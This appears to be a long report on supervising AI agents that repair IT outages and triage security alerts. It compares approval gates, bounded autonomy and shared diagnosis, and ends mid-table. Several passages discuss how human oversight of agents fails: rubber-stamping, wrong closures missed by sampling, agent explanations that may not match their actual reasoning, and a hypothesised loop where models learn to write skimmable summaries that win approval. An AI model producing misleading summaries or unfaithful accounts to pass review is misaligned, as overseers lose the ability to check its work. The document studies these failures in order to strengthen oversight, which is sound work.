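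Most agents that handle IT alerts probably aren't high-risk systems anyway. Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes AI systems used as "safety components" in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, which includes cloud providers and data centres. Recital 55, part of the Act's preamble, describes safety components as systems that directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, or people's health and safety and property, such as a system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. An agent that restarts an online shop's checkout service hardly fits this description, though one that manages a data centre's cooling might.

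Under the same recital, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not qualify. An agent that only triages alerts for a security operations center would therefore not qualify. A company couldn't rely on this exclusion for an agent that blocks intruders and also repairs outages. It would have to check whether the agent protects anything physical. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but recitals create no duties, so the boundary may shift once judges have considered it.

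The AI Act's duties for Annex III systems do not apply yet. They were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, moved the date to 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A company that adopts approval gates for ordinary IT repairs today is making an engineering choice that the Act does not compel.

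### Who takes the blame

An approval gate records who agreed to a change, which appeals to companies that want somebody to be accountable. But in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a person who works beside an automated system can take the blame for its failures, even if that person had little control over what happened. This protects the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

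One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, but the control room light showed only whether the system had signalled it to close. Operators took the light to mean that the valve was shut, and they received much of the blame for the accident.

An engineer who has to approve a rollback at 3 a.m. could end up in the same position. Suppose the agent's summary doesn't mention that the old release can't read new orders, and the engineer approves. The log will show who approved the rollback and when, but not that checking the summary would have taken an hour or that the shop was losing sales every minute.

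Elish's argument is strongest against approval steps that people can't use properly. A supporter of approval can answer that approvers need the evidence, enough time to read it and the authority to refuse a change without having to justify the delay. Article 26 of the AI Act similarly requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A company that routes every trivial change through a tired engineer meets none of these conditions, even if its records are complete.

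### Delay and habit

Opponents object that waiting for a person prolongs the outage. The length of the delay depends on when the engineer is paged. Palcuie allows five to ten minutes between the page and arriving at the computer, and the Kiro agent took more than 13 minutes to reach its Sunday morning diagnosis. If the alarm pages the engineer and starts the agent at the same time, the engineer can be ready when the approval request arrives, and approval adds only the time it takes to read the request. If the agent pages the engineer only after writing a fix, approval also adds the time the engineer takes to get to the computer.

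Krafton's results suggest that repairs can be quick with people in charge. Its average repair time fell from 53.5 minutes to 10.3 while human responders remained in control, though Kim credits the company's response process, not AI. Ten minutes may be acceptable for a game, but it is far too slow if an intruder is copying a customer database.

The other objection is that people who approve request after request stop reading them. Budichenko, speaking to site reliability engineers, lists the complaint that people "rubber-stamp AI suggestions", and measured approval rates can show how often they do. OneUptime, which makes monitoring software, shows how the habit could form. Its founder, Nawaz Dhandala, says in DevOps Paradox's *Can AI Take Your On-Call Shift?* (2026) that a person must still approve any repair to production. According to the programme's notes, his 22 engineers also ship half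 a million lines of AI-written code a week and read almost none of it. Engineers used to skipping the code seem unlikely to study a repair closely when they are on call at night.

Microsoft's advice on when to stop requiring approval has the same problem. Microsoft suggests watching the agent's proposals for two to four weeks, then switching to Autonomous mode for the ones the team always approves. But the team could be approving everything because the agent is reliable or because they have stopped checking. To tell which, someone would have to review a sample of the approved changes and see whether they were right.

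Supporters answer both objections by requiring approval only for actions that are risky or hard to reverse. LegalZoom's engineers admit that approval is just overhead for frequent, low-risk changes, but insist on it for production data. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes Google's approach, which is to assess the risk of each proposed action and start new agents at levels where a person approves. ManageEngine lets customers approve a type of repair in advance, such as restarting a service, and still require explicit consent for sensitive systems. Fewer requests should mean less waiting, and an engineer who sees three requests a week has more reason to read each one than an engineer who sees thirty a day.

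This reply moves much of the responsibility to whoever decides which actions are risky. Restarting a web server is usually harmless, but restarting a database mid-transfer may not be. Forty restarts that are each safe can still take checkout offline if the agent does them all at once, so the rules must limit the number of actions as well as their type. The agent also shouldn't rate the risk of its own proposals, because a model that has misread the cause may misjudge the danger too. A fixed list avoids that problem but can stop the agent from carrying out its own repair plan, as happened to Takayama with the firewall rule.

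Supporters who make this reply no longer ask for approval of every change, so they have moved partway towards supervision by exception. They still want evidence that a type of action is harmless before an agent may take it alone. In the memory leak example, they might let the agent restart one copy of checkout at a time but would still wake an engineer for the rollback.

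## The case for letting automation act within limits

Supporters of supervision by exception would let automation make routine, reversible repairs without human approval, so that people have time to review exceptions, samples of the repairs, and the limits themselves.

The first argument for automated repair is speed. The full disk at Huawei Cloud affected a database within two minutes, less time than Palcuie allows for an engineer to reach a computer, so a fault like this spreads before anyone can approve a repair. *Deoxys* (2024), a paper on choosing repairs for faulty machines in a large cloud, points out that root cause analysis can take hours or even days, which is too long for customers to wait. Engineers or software must therefore choose a repair with limited information, and an engineer who has just woken up may know little more than the software does.

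Many repairs are also routine. TechTarget quotes Itiel Shwartz, co-founder of the supplier Komodor, who says its agent can solve "something like 30% of the cases" alone and then inform a person. This supplier's claim comes with no data and no definition of a solved case.

Routine repairs still go wrong, so supporters care most about whether someone can undo them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) ranks reversibility above every other criterion because it "converts an error into a cost". Wrongly restarting one copy of the online shop's checkout service may lose a few orders, while wrongly deleting the order database could ruin the business. Ghanem proposes an "action envelope", a set of reversible actions that a named person authorises in advance. The machine can take these actions at full speed, but only people can change the set. The named person can decide during working hours,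 with colleagues to consult, and one decision covers thousands of later repairs.

### From repair scripts to AI agents

Large companies let automation act within limits long before they had language models. Facebook introduced Facebook Auto-Remediation (FBAR) in 2011. One of its engineers had begun writing repair scripts because the infrastructure was growing too fast for his team to fix small faults by hand. His account on Facebook's engineering blog describes how FBAR handles a failed hard drive in a web server. After the monitoring system raises an alert, FBAR confirms the failure, takes the server out of service and requests a new drive. Once a technician has fitted the drive, FBAR tests the server and returns it to service. Two engineers maintained FBAR, which by Facebook's own count did the work of about 200 administrators.

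By 2020, Facebook was running regular hardware checks on each server and using its repair software, FBAR, to act on the resulting alerts (Facebook, 2020). InfoQ (2020) reports that FBAR repeats the check to verify a failure, and that a second tool opens a ticket for a person if the repair doesn't work. According to a talk that InfoQ cites, 94% of alarms cleared without human intervention. But some of those alarms may have been false, and some of the faults may have come back.

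Microsoft has published more careful measurements. *Predictive and Adaptive Failure Mitigation to Avert Production Cloud VM Interruptions* (Levy, Yao and colleagues, 2020) describes Narya, a system that predicts which machines in the Azure cloud are about to fail. Each machine runs several virtual machines, which customers rent as separate computers. Narya can keep new virtual machines off a suspect machine, move existing ones elsewhere while they keep running, or send the machine for repair. It tries different responses on different machines and learns which causes the fewest interruptions.

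In March 2020 Narya reduced interruptions from the hardware faults it covers by about 26% compared with the fixed policy it replaced. Choosing the best available response every time would have reduced them by about 35%. The researchers also describe a machine with a predicted 70% chance of failing. Nobody acted on the prediction, and the machine crashed 31 hours later, taking its 17 virtual machines offline for 74 minutes.

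About one in five of Narya's predictions was wrong, but these errors were less serious because Narya favours responses that do little harm to a healthy machine. Microsoft's successor to Narya began operating in 2024 and also manages the physical repair. Ozturk, Boyd and colleagues claim in *Azure’s shift-left solution for preventing workload downtime* that the successor cut reboots by a further 36% or more.

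Narya's 26% comes from comparing two automatic policies, so it doesn't show that automation does better than an engineer who approves each repair. FBAR and Narya also choose from repairs that engineers wrote in advance, mostly for broken hardware. An AI agent can write a command that nobody has tried before, so their record supports limiting an agent to a short list of tested repairs more than it supports letting it run any command it chooses.

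LaunchDarkly, which sells tools for releasing software gradually, has applied part of this approach to AI agents. In *Stories from the Factory Floor*, Salem (2026) describes how his team there uses three agents. The first investigates each alert and writes a repair plan if it has at least medium confidence that the problem is real. The second checks the plan against the original evidence and can rewrite or reject it. The third writes the code and opens a pull request, a proposed change that the on-call engineer reviews before it takes effect. The agents therefore triage by exception, but the repair still goes through an approval gate. Salem gives no figures for how often the agents are right.

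### The limits and the errors they address

The online shop could let an agent repair its forty copies of checkout under the following policy.

| Limit | Rule for checkout | Error it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| List of permitted actions | Restart a copy or return it to the previous release | A destructive or untested repair |
| Narrow credentials | No access to any other service | A command that reaches the wrong system |
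| Cap on blast radius | At most four copies out of service at once | One bad decision that stops all sales |
| Rate limit | At most six restarts an hour and one rollback a day | A harmless action repeated until it does harm |
| Trial on a small share | Roll back two copies and watch them for 15 minutes | A plausible repair that doesn't work |
| Verification and automatic rollback | Test memory growth and payments after each step, and undo a release change that doesn't help | A repair that hides the fault or adds another |
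| Stop after repeated failures | Page an engineer after two failed repairs | More and more changes based on a wrong diagnosis |
| Escalation when evidence conflicts | Page an engineer if the measurements point to different causes | A guess between causes that the data can't separate |

As with an approval gate, software outside the agent has to enforce these rules. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that Google's agents may not use their developers' standing credentials. Each agent needs its own identity and receives access only when a task requires it. At LaunchDarkly, by contrast, a person had to authorise the connection to the code store, so the agent's pull requests appear under that person's name. This could confuse anyone who later tries to find out who made a change.

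A fixed cap on the blast radius can be too loose at busy times. For example, Google's engineers say that diverting traffic away from a group of machines is safe on an ordinary day but risky when the region is near its peak. Their control software checks spare capacity first, whether the request comes from a person or an agent. Google also requires any tool an agent uses to offer a dry run, which predicts the effects of a command without carrying it out.

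Rate limits matter because software repeats its mistakes quickly. Levy and colleagues found that outdated prediction rules sometimes flagged many healthy machines in a short time. At LaunchDarkly, an error that fired five times would have produced five nearly identical plans and pull requests, so the agents now check for an existing ticket before starting work.

LaunchDarkly's *Stories from the Factory Floor* (2026) also describes a trial on a small share of users. An engineer changed a page to use a newer version of an internal service. The company's release software showed the change to some users and kept a comparison group on the old version. Errors appeared for 13 of the 243 users with the change and none of the 250 without it, and the software reversed the change automatically. If the change had made no difference, all 13 errors would have occurred in the group with the change only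 about once in 10,000 trials.

The same trial could easily have missed a rarer fault. If the change had broken the page for one user in a thousand, there would have been a 78% chance that none of the 243 saw an error. A trial also can't detect harm that nobody measures.

Trials protect against bad repairs as well as bad releases. Narya's engineers expected that a type of restart that preserves customers' work would help with failing disks, and a few early tests had gone well. When they tried it on 51 machines in production, it succeeded on none.

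Verification should use a different measurement from the one that raised the alert, so the policy tests how fast checkout's memory use is growing. A security team can make an action reverse itself, for example by blocking a suspicious address for only an hour. Ghanem would let an agent disconnect a production machine without human approval only if the team has tested the automatic process for restoring it.

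When the evidence conflicts, the automation can stop or follow a fixed order of priority. LaunchDarkly's agents put ambiguous or unsafe cases in a column marked "Waiting", explain what a person should check and notify the on-call engineer. Narya applies the response that ranks higher on a list, which is reasonable when every listed response is fairly safe. A second AI model can check the first one's plan, but Ghanem warns that models with similar training tend to make the same mistakes.

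### The checkout policy on two nights

At 1:00 a.m., memory use passes 90% on three copies of the checkout service. The agent restarts them one at a time, and memory use falls at once. Ten minutes later it is climbing as fast as before, so the agent records a failed repair.

The agent then places a test order to confirm that the previous release can read orders saved by the new one, and rolls back two copies. The two releases serve customers side by side for 15 minutes. Memory use stays level on the two rolled-back copies and keeps climbing on the other 38, while payments succeed equally often on both releases. The agent rolls back the rest, four at a time, and finishes by about 1:45 without waking anyone. An engineer reads its report at nine and looks for the leak in the new code.

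A month later the same alert fires, but this time the payment database is slow. Checkout is holding thousands of unfinished orders in memory while it waits. The agent restarts three copies, and the customers whose orders they were handling have to start again. Memory use soon climbs again. The agent rolls back two copies and finds that memory climbs equally fast on both releases, so the release can't be the cause. It returns the two copies to the current release and pages an engineer at 1:25, because two repairs have failed.

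The limits kept the wrong repairs to five of the forty copies, and the engineer starts with useful evidence. But the agent spent 25 minutes on a fault it couldn't fix, and an approval gate would have involved a person from the start. The shop could shorten the delay by paging an engineer after the first failed restart while the rollback trial continues. This would also wake someone on the first night, so the shop has to decide whether 15 minutes of slow payments justifies waking an engineer.

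### How a type of action earns autonomy

A team can give an agent more freedom in four steps: the agent first observes, then proposes actions, then acts with approval, and finally acts alone. The team should grant permission separately for each type of action, since an agent that restarts the checkout service reliably may still be poor at choosing when to roll it back. Komodor's *How AI SRE Agent Reduces MTTR and Operational Toil at Scale* describes such an agent, which can restart a crashed program alone but waits for approval before rolling back a database. Customers can extend its permissions as it proves reliable.

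While the agent observes, it records the repair it would have chosen, and engineers deal with the incident as usual. The team then compares the agent's choice with the engineers' repair. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe a test that counts an agent's answer as correct only if it names the exact repair, including the program and version, so "roll back" alone isn't enough. Google repeats such tests every night on recent incidents.

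When the agent only proposes repairs, engineers can judge its evidence before doing the work themselves. When it acts with approval, the team also learns whether the credentials, caps and automatic rollback work. Google treats approval mainly as a short stage that builds confidence in the safety checks, or as a fallback when a check fails. Google requires much stronger evidence before it lets an agent act alone, and allows this only in well-defined situations.

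A long run of successes is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If 3% of an agent's restarts did harm, it would still have about a 5% chance of completing 100 restarts without doing any. A hundred harmless restarts are therefore good evidence that the failure rate is below about 3%, but equally good evidence that it is below 1% would take about 300. The restarts should also cover busy periods and unusual faults, because results from quiet nights are weak evidence of how the agent will perform on a sale day.

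Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*, express the link between trust and autonomy as a formula:

A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T)

Here A is the agent's autonomy, C the complexity of the task, R its risk and T the trust the agent has earned, all from 0 to 1. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much complexity and risk count. Suppose both weights are 0.5, and a task has medium complexity (0.5) and the highest possible risk (1). With no trust, autonomy is 0.25, and the agent only advises. With trust of 0.9, autonomy rises to 0.925. This falls in the framework's top level, where people mostly audit decisions and set policy.

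Under this formula, a good enough record can outweigh any risk. That seems wrong for actions nobody can undo, because a long record of correct deletions doesn't help recover a database deleted by mistake. Ghanem's criteria are safer here because they require approval for actions that are hard to reverse or could do severe harm, whenever there is time for a proper review.

A team should withdraw an action's autonomy when its repairs start to fail more often. *Hardware remediation at scale*, a paper from Facebook, describes software that monitors how well automatic repairs work over time. A sudden rise in the number of repairs is another warning. After a firmware update in mid-2020, a rule in Microsoft's Narya system began to flag many more machines, including healthy ones, and a separate monitor caught the change. Engineers can pause a faulty rule while they correct it.

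A new AI model should not inherit its predecessor's permissions until it has passed the same tests. An agent should also lose its permissions when its environment changes, for example when the checkout service moves to a new database, until it passes the tests again. It makes sense to let software withdraw permissions immediately but require a person to restore them.

### How much a sample of closed alerts reveals

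Supervision by exception relies largely on sampling to find wrongly closed alerts. In the earlier example of 20,000 alerts a day, the AI triage system closes 19,507, five of which are real.

Suppose the staff review a random 500 of the closed alerts each day. At five minutes each, this takes about 42 hours, slightly more than the 493 alerts that the system passes to them take. With 5 wrong closures among the 19,507 closed alerts, the sample contains 0.13 wrong closures on average, and on about 88% of days it contains none.

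A sample with no errors is weak evidence that the system is working. If a share p of all closed alerts were wrongly closed, the chance of finding none of them in a sample of 500 would be (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰. At p = 0.6% that chance is about 5%, so a clean sample rules out only error rates above roughly 0.6%, with 95% confidence. An error rate of 0.6% across the 19,507 alerts closed each day would mean 117 wrong closures a day. The system passes on 95 real alerts a day, so it could be missing more than half of all real alerts and still produce a clean sample.

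Twelve clean days, or 6,000 alerts, would lower the bound to about 0.05%, or 10 wrong closures a day. This holds only if nothing changes in the meantime, because a new alert rule, an updated model or a different kind of attack would mean that the earlier days no longer describe the current system. Staff would also have spent 500 hours on the review. If the true number stays at five a day, there is about a 79% chance that the alerts they reviewed would include at least one wrong closure. The calculation also assumes that staff recognise every wrong closure they read, and the bound doubles if they miss half.

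A risk-weighted sample finds errors faster. Suppose 2,000 of the closed alerts involve customer data, administrator accounts or cases where the triage system was unsure, and four of the five wrong closures are among them. If staff review 400 alerts from this group and 100 from the rest, they will find 0.8 wrong closures a day on average, about six times as many as before. They still need to review the other 100 because the team may be wrong about where the risk lies. The fifth wrong closure is among the remaining 17,507 alerts, so a daily sample of 100 would catch an error like it about once in 175 days.

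Later incident reports can reveal errors that the samples missed. When the company confirms a break-in, someone should search the closed alerts for any the intruder set off and find out why the system dismissed them. Complaints can also reveal problems. Levy and colleagues began to monitor customers' support tickets because Narya could cause harm that its own measure of interruptions didn't include. Google's Detectr system groups complaints from social media, support requests and forums to find outages that the company's monitoring missed. Papapanagiotou and colleagues say it was the main means of escalating many outages, though they don't say how many.

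Customers complain only after the harm has begun, and only about what they notice. They will notice that they can't pay, but they may not notice for months that someone has copied their card numbers.

### Exceptions that the automation doesn't recognise

Critics of supervision by exception object that people see an exception only if the automation classifies it as one. An agent that is confidently wrong would not escalate the error. Having the agent report its confidence helps only if its confidence is lower when it is wrong.

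Supporters can reply that most of their limits don't depend on the agent's judgement. On the second night, the agent never worked out what was wrong with the slow database, but it still stopped because memory kept climbing and the policy allowed only two failed repairs. A cap on how much of the system a repair can affect also applies whether the decision is good or bad. Independent systems can catch failures that another system misses. Narya failed to predict about half of the relevant hardware failures, but Azure's older monitoring still detected machines that had stopped responding.

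How a team records exceptions also matters. Salem considered using LaunchDarkly's "Won't Fix" label for cases that an agent couldn't finish. But agents treat that label as a person's decision to decline the work, so they would have suppressed the next alert about the same fault even though nobody had looked at the first. He created a separate "Waiting" column to prevent this.

This reply is less convincing when a repair passes every test. Suppose the faulty checkout release also contained a security fix, which the rollback on the first night would have removed. Memory use would be level and payments would succeed, so the agent would report a successful repair even though the shop was open to attack. The team could add a rule that blocks rollbacks past a security fix, but only if someone had foreseen the problem or learned of it from an earlier incident.

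The limits also protect much less against wrong closures than against wrong actions. Closing an alert changes nothing in the running system, so there is no blast radius to cap and no failed repair to count. A team can bar the automation from closing certain kinds of alert, such as those about administrator accounts, and have people read all of them. For the rest, the team has to rely on samples and later reports. In the example, a random sample of 500 closures a day would find a wrong one about once every eight days.

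## The case for keeping people involved in diagnosis

Approval gates and supervision by exception both bring in a person after the agent has finished investigating. An engineer who approves a rollback has only the agent's own list of the explanations it ruled out. When the checkout policy pages an engineer after two failed repairs, that person has to start from evidence the agent chose to collect. Supporters of the third view think people can't judge work well if they didn't follow it, so they want the agent to do most of the searching and a person to do part of the reasoning. That way, someone knows the system well enough to disagree with the agent or continue without it.

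InfoQ (2026) reports a similar warning from Uptime Labs, which runs practice incidents for engineers. Responders who join after an AI system has done much of the initial investigation may lack the context they need, and may still be responsible for decisions they no longer have the expertise to make confidently. Uptime Labs sells training, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the argument is much older than AI agents.

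### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is about industrial plants and aircraft. Bainbridge argues that designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the rest to the operator, which makes the hard parts of the job harder. The operator must also check that the automation is working and take over when it isn't.

An operator who takes over has to know how the plant behaves. Bainbridge argues that people build this knowledge only by using it and seeing the results, and that they recall it less readily if they seldom need it. The operator also has to know what the plant is currently doing. Operators who ran a plant by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An on-call engineer who has just woken up has not had time to do this.

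Checking the automation is no easier. A company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions faster or better than a person, then asks a person to confirm that they are right. The person can't repeat the computer's work in real time, so they can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". An engineer who receives a diagnosis based on 200 queries has much the same problem.

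She also noted a concern that automated plants were relying on operators who had learned by running them manually, and that later operators would lack this experience. Many engineers who now review agents' diagnoses learned by diagnosing faults themselves. Engineers hired today may not get the same practice.

Some of Bainbridge's argument applies poorly to IT. She worried about physical skills, such as adjusting a valve smoothly, but a rollback command works equally well whoever types it. She also observed that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of practice, so her argument applies more to a team whose agent escalates one fault a month than to a team that handles ten a day. She predicted that people would lose skill but didn't measure how much.

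Her remedies include simulator practice and a short period of manual control in each shift. She also suggests that computers could support human decisions instead of making them. She argues that if a person must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and work at a speed that the person can follow, even if this is less efficient.

### Automation as a team member

In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player*, Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) studied how people coordinate and drew up ten requirements for software that works alongside them. Nash (2024) presented these requirements and Bainbridge's argument to reliability engineers in *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software*. She also presented her finding that people had to intervene in 75% of the software incidents that involved automation.

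One requirement is that software make its intentions obvious. Klein and colleagues mention pilots who couldn't tell what their flight computer was doing, why, or what it would do next. During an incident, an agent could write "I'm checking whether the errors come from one machine, because that would rule out the card processor" before it runs the query. An engineer who sees only a log of finished commands learns about a pointless search too late to prevent it.

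Team members must also be able to predict one another. Klein and colleagues point out that making software more adaptable can make it less predictable. This is a particular problem with language models, which may investigate the same alert differently from one night to the next. A team could require the agent to start with the same few checks every time and record its findings in the same format, and could forbid certain actions.

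An engineer should also be able to redirect the agent partway through its work without losing what it has already found, for example by telling it to leave the release alone and look at the database. A Deny button can only stop the agent. In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) regard being able to redirect software, and to see what it is doing and will do next, as the basis of cooperation between people and machines.

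Software should also warn people before it reaches its limits. An autopilot can correct for ice on a wing without the crew noticing, until it no longer can and they have to take over a plane that is already hard to fly. Similarly, an agent that keeps restarting the online shop's checkout service may hide a memory leak until the restarts stop helping. While the service still works, the agent should report that the restarts are becoming more frequent.

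In 2004, Klein and colleagues thought that no automation that existed or was expected soon could cooperate as fully as a person. Language models have made part of the problem easier, since an engineer can now question an agent and give it instructions in ordinary English. But an agent's account of its reasoning may not match what led to its actions.

### What changes with AI agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) extend Bainbridge's argument to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They claim that "oversight degrades the overseer" because supervising an agent gives people less practice in the skills they need to supervise it. An agent also produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can review them. The person supervising it is often using it for their own work, so they have a reason to let it continue.

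They also describe a possible feedback loop. A tired reviewer approves a confident, easily skimmed summary. If the developer treats that approval as a sign of good work and trains the model on it, the model may learn to write more such summaries, which make careful review even less likely.

Mitchell and colleagues ask developers to build agents that make people think before approving an action. For example, an agent could have reviewers record their own view before it shows its recommendation, or prompt them to state the assumption behind an approval. It could also group related actions so that people don't have to judge each one separately. Like supporters of supervision by exception, the researchers want limits on what an agent may do without approval.

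The researchers ask employers to schedule regular work without AI, rotate people between tasks and enforce breaks. Reviewers shouldn't benefit personally from approving an agent's work or have productivity targets that discourage careful checking. Employers can also plant known errors, called seeded faults, in an agent's output and give a break or more training to reviewers who miss them. The researchers warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the results.

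The paper argues for a position and reports no new experiment. It cites research on automation bias and on how people are more likely to agree with an answer they see before forming their own. The cited evidence closest to incident response is about experienced software developers who supervised coding agents. They treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

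The evidence that supervision itself erodes skill is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but writing an essay is very different from supervising an agent. They also cite personal accounts from a blog and Reddit.

The feedback loop is hypothetical, and it requires a developer to train on reviewers' approvals. A company whose supplier doesn't do this would avoid the loop, though its engineers could still get out of practice. Mitchell and colleagues recommend using several of their measures together but don't test any combination.

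### One incident, diagnosed together

Engineers already work with agents in roughly this way. A writer for The Coder Cafe, a software newsletter, used Google's Gemini to search measurements while he investigated a disk failure. Gemini found small changes in disk delays and memory use that had occurred hours before the first alert. Each measurement was still within its normal range, and he thinks a person watching the charts would almost certainly have missed the pattern.

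A team could make this kind of cooperation standard. Suppose one in ten payments at the online shop starts to fail at 2:05 p.m. The alert pages the on-call engineer and opens a timeline that she and the agent share. The agent notes there that a new release reached half of the checkout service's forty copies at 1:50. It also drafts an explanation but doesn't show it until the engineer has recorded her own.

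At 2:09 the engineer writes that the release is probably at fault. If so, payments should fail only on the twenty copies running it. The agent looks for evidence for and against this. The failures began soon after the release, but payments fail equally often on the old and new releases. The engineer marks her hypothesis as rejected and leaves it on the timeline so that a colleague who joins later won't test it again.

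The agent then shows its own explanation. It suspects a fault at the card processor because, according to the error messages, the processor refused the payments. It proposes sending all payments through a backup processor. The engineer asks it to check first whether all forty copies are affected. The agent finds that every failure comes from four copies, two on each release, so a general fault at the processor is unlikely.

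The engineer remembers that the security team planned to replace the key that checkout uses to identify itself to the processor. She asks the agent whether every copy has loaded the new key, and it finds that the same four haven't. She approves a restart of one copy. Payments through that copy succeed, so she approves restarts of the other three, and the problem is fixed by 2:25.

With an ordinary approval gate, she might have seen only a request to switch to the backup processor, supported by hundreds of error messages. If the backup uses a different key, switching would have worked and hidden the fault in the four copies. But the example depends on her knowing about the key, and an agent with access to the security team's plans might have found the cause without her.

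The timeline needn't be much extra work. Security analysts already record their hypotheses and the steps of their analysis, according to *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (2025). But this procedure is too slow for a fault that spreads in seconds. Bainbridge accepts that very fast failures need an automatic response, so the agent could contain the damage first and work out the cause with an engineer afterwards.

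### Staff time, volume and what analysts prefer

Shared diagnosis takes time. If the shop has twenty incidents a week, and an engineer spends half an hour on each instead of the five minutes needed to read a finished diagnosis, the team spends about eight more hours a week. It can also make the result worse. Bainbridge cites a study in which a system performed worse with computer assistance because the operator still made the decisions and had to check the computer as well.

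Shared diagnosis would take much more staff time in a SOC. In the earlier example, 493 alerts reach people every day, and spending twenty minutes on each would take about twenty shifts instead of five. Shared diagnosis also wouldn't help with the alerts that the AI triage system closes, because nobody investigates those.

Papapanagiotou and colleagues at Google call it "counterproductive" to artificially preserve manual skills that can't keep up with the size of the system. They want engineers to spend less time responding to incidents and more time designing the systems that respond. Supporters of shared diagnosis can reply that designers also need to know how systems fail, and that someone must still take over when the automation fails. Google has also shown a more cooperative approach. *How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages* (Carlesso, 2026) follows a simulated incident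 in which an engineer works with an agent from the first alert to the written review.

Analysts may not want to share the work with automation. *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers* (Tilbury and Flowerday, 2025) surveyed 720 analysts about two stages of incident response and found that they preferred tasks to be handled entirely by people or entirely by automation, rather than shared between them. One interviewee in *An Interview Study on Third-Party Cyber Threat Hunting Processes* (2024), which covers teams that search for hidden intruders in US government networks, similarly said that hunting "should start where automation stops".

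This preference may be sensible because, when an engineer and an agent share a task, each may leave a check to the other. Bainbridge similarly argues that people need to know which tasks the computer is handling and how.

Supporters can answer that the survey measured analysts' preferences, not their performance. Preferences can also change with experience. In *Testing SOAR Tools in Use* (2022), a study of software that automates security work, analysts wanted automation more than any other feature before they tried the tools. After using them, several worried about too much automation, and one wanted a way to double-check the automation's work. Tilbury and Flowerday had also argued in *Humans and Automation* that a SOC gains little from relying purely on analysts or purely on automation.

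Still, a company can't ignore what its analysts want. An engineer who dislikes having to record a hypothesis can type "unknown" and wait for the agent's answer. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that people may dislike systems designed to make them rely less on AI. Little research has examined whether shared diagnosis works in practice. Ndichu and colleagues found that studies of AI in SOCs mostly cover automation that acts alone or tools that assist an analyst, and that collaboration in which people and software adapt to each other remains "largely unrealized".

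The most practical version of this view limits shared diagnosis to unfamiliar or serious incidents, plus a random sample of ordinary ones for practice. If the online shop did this for a quarter of its incidents, the extra work would fall to about two hours a week. The shop could also give engineers some incidents to diagnose without the agent, which would suit analysts who want a clear division of work. Neither Bainbridge nor Mitchell and colleagues quantify how much practice is enough, so a company would have to test whether its engineers can still find a fault unaided.

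## Whether people check reliable automation too little

All three views depend on someone checking the automation's work, whether that is a proposed rollback, a sample of closed alerts or a hypothesis on a shared timeline. The classic evidence that people check poorly when automation is usually right comes from flight simulations in the 1990s, though critics dispute whether the participants did anything wrong.

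### Watching gauges that software already watches

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested 40 people in two experiments on a simple computer flight simulation. A technical report by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, appears to describe the first experiment in detail.

Twenty-four adults did three tasks at once. They used a joystick to keep a target in the middle of a window, and they ran pumps to keep two fuel tanks at a set level. Software handled most of the third task, which was to watch four temperature and pressure gauges and correct any that went out of range. When the software caught a fault, a red light came on and the software fixed the fault within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice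 the fault and press the right key.

Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults. For half of the participants, the software's reliability stayed constant, at either 14 or 9 faults caught per block. For the other half, it alternated between those two levels from block to block. The researchers told all participants that the software would miss some faults, which they had to catch themselves, but also that they should focus on the joystick and the fuel.

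At first, both groups were about equally good at catching the faults that the software missed. From the second block on, the group whose software varied in reliability did significantly better. Its detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the constant-reliability group's rate stayed low. For the last 20 minutes, participants had to catch every fault without the software. The constant-reliability group improved but still didn't reach the other group's level.

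Whether the constant software caught 14 faults or 9 each time made no significant difference to how well people checked it. They checked poorly even when it missed almost half of the faults. The researchers had predicted that consistency would matter, because people may form an early opinion of a device that always behaves the same way and then stop revising it. An engineer could do this with an agent whose error rate has stayed the same since the team installed it.

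In the second experiment, people had only the gauges to watch. They caught the faults the software missed very efficiently, and the software's reliability made no difference.

### Missed events and wrong advice

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who had a computer aid with people who had only their instruments. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the figures for what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students steered a simulated aircraft with a joystick while responding to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. For half of them, an aid announced the events and recommended a response. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The researchers had told these students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always right.

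The students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for those without it. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or about 65%. Almost a quarter of them followed all six, and only one followed none.

The score for wrong instructions mixes complacency with automation bias because the experiment recorded only button presses. A student might have pressed the button without looking at the gauge, which is complacency, or seen a normal reading and pressed it anyway, which is automation bias.

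The aid announced 94% of events, but when Skitka asked these students afterwards, their average guess was 81%. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds.

Even so, the aid helped overall. The table shows the average number of correct responses. The first and last rows come from Skitka, and the middle row is calculated by subtraction.

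| | With the aid | Without the aid | Difference |
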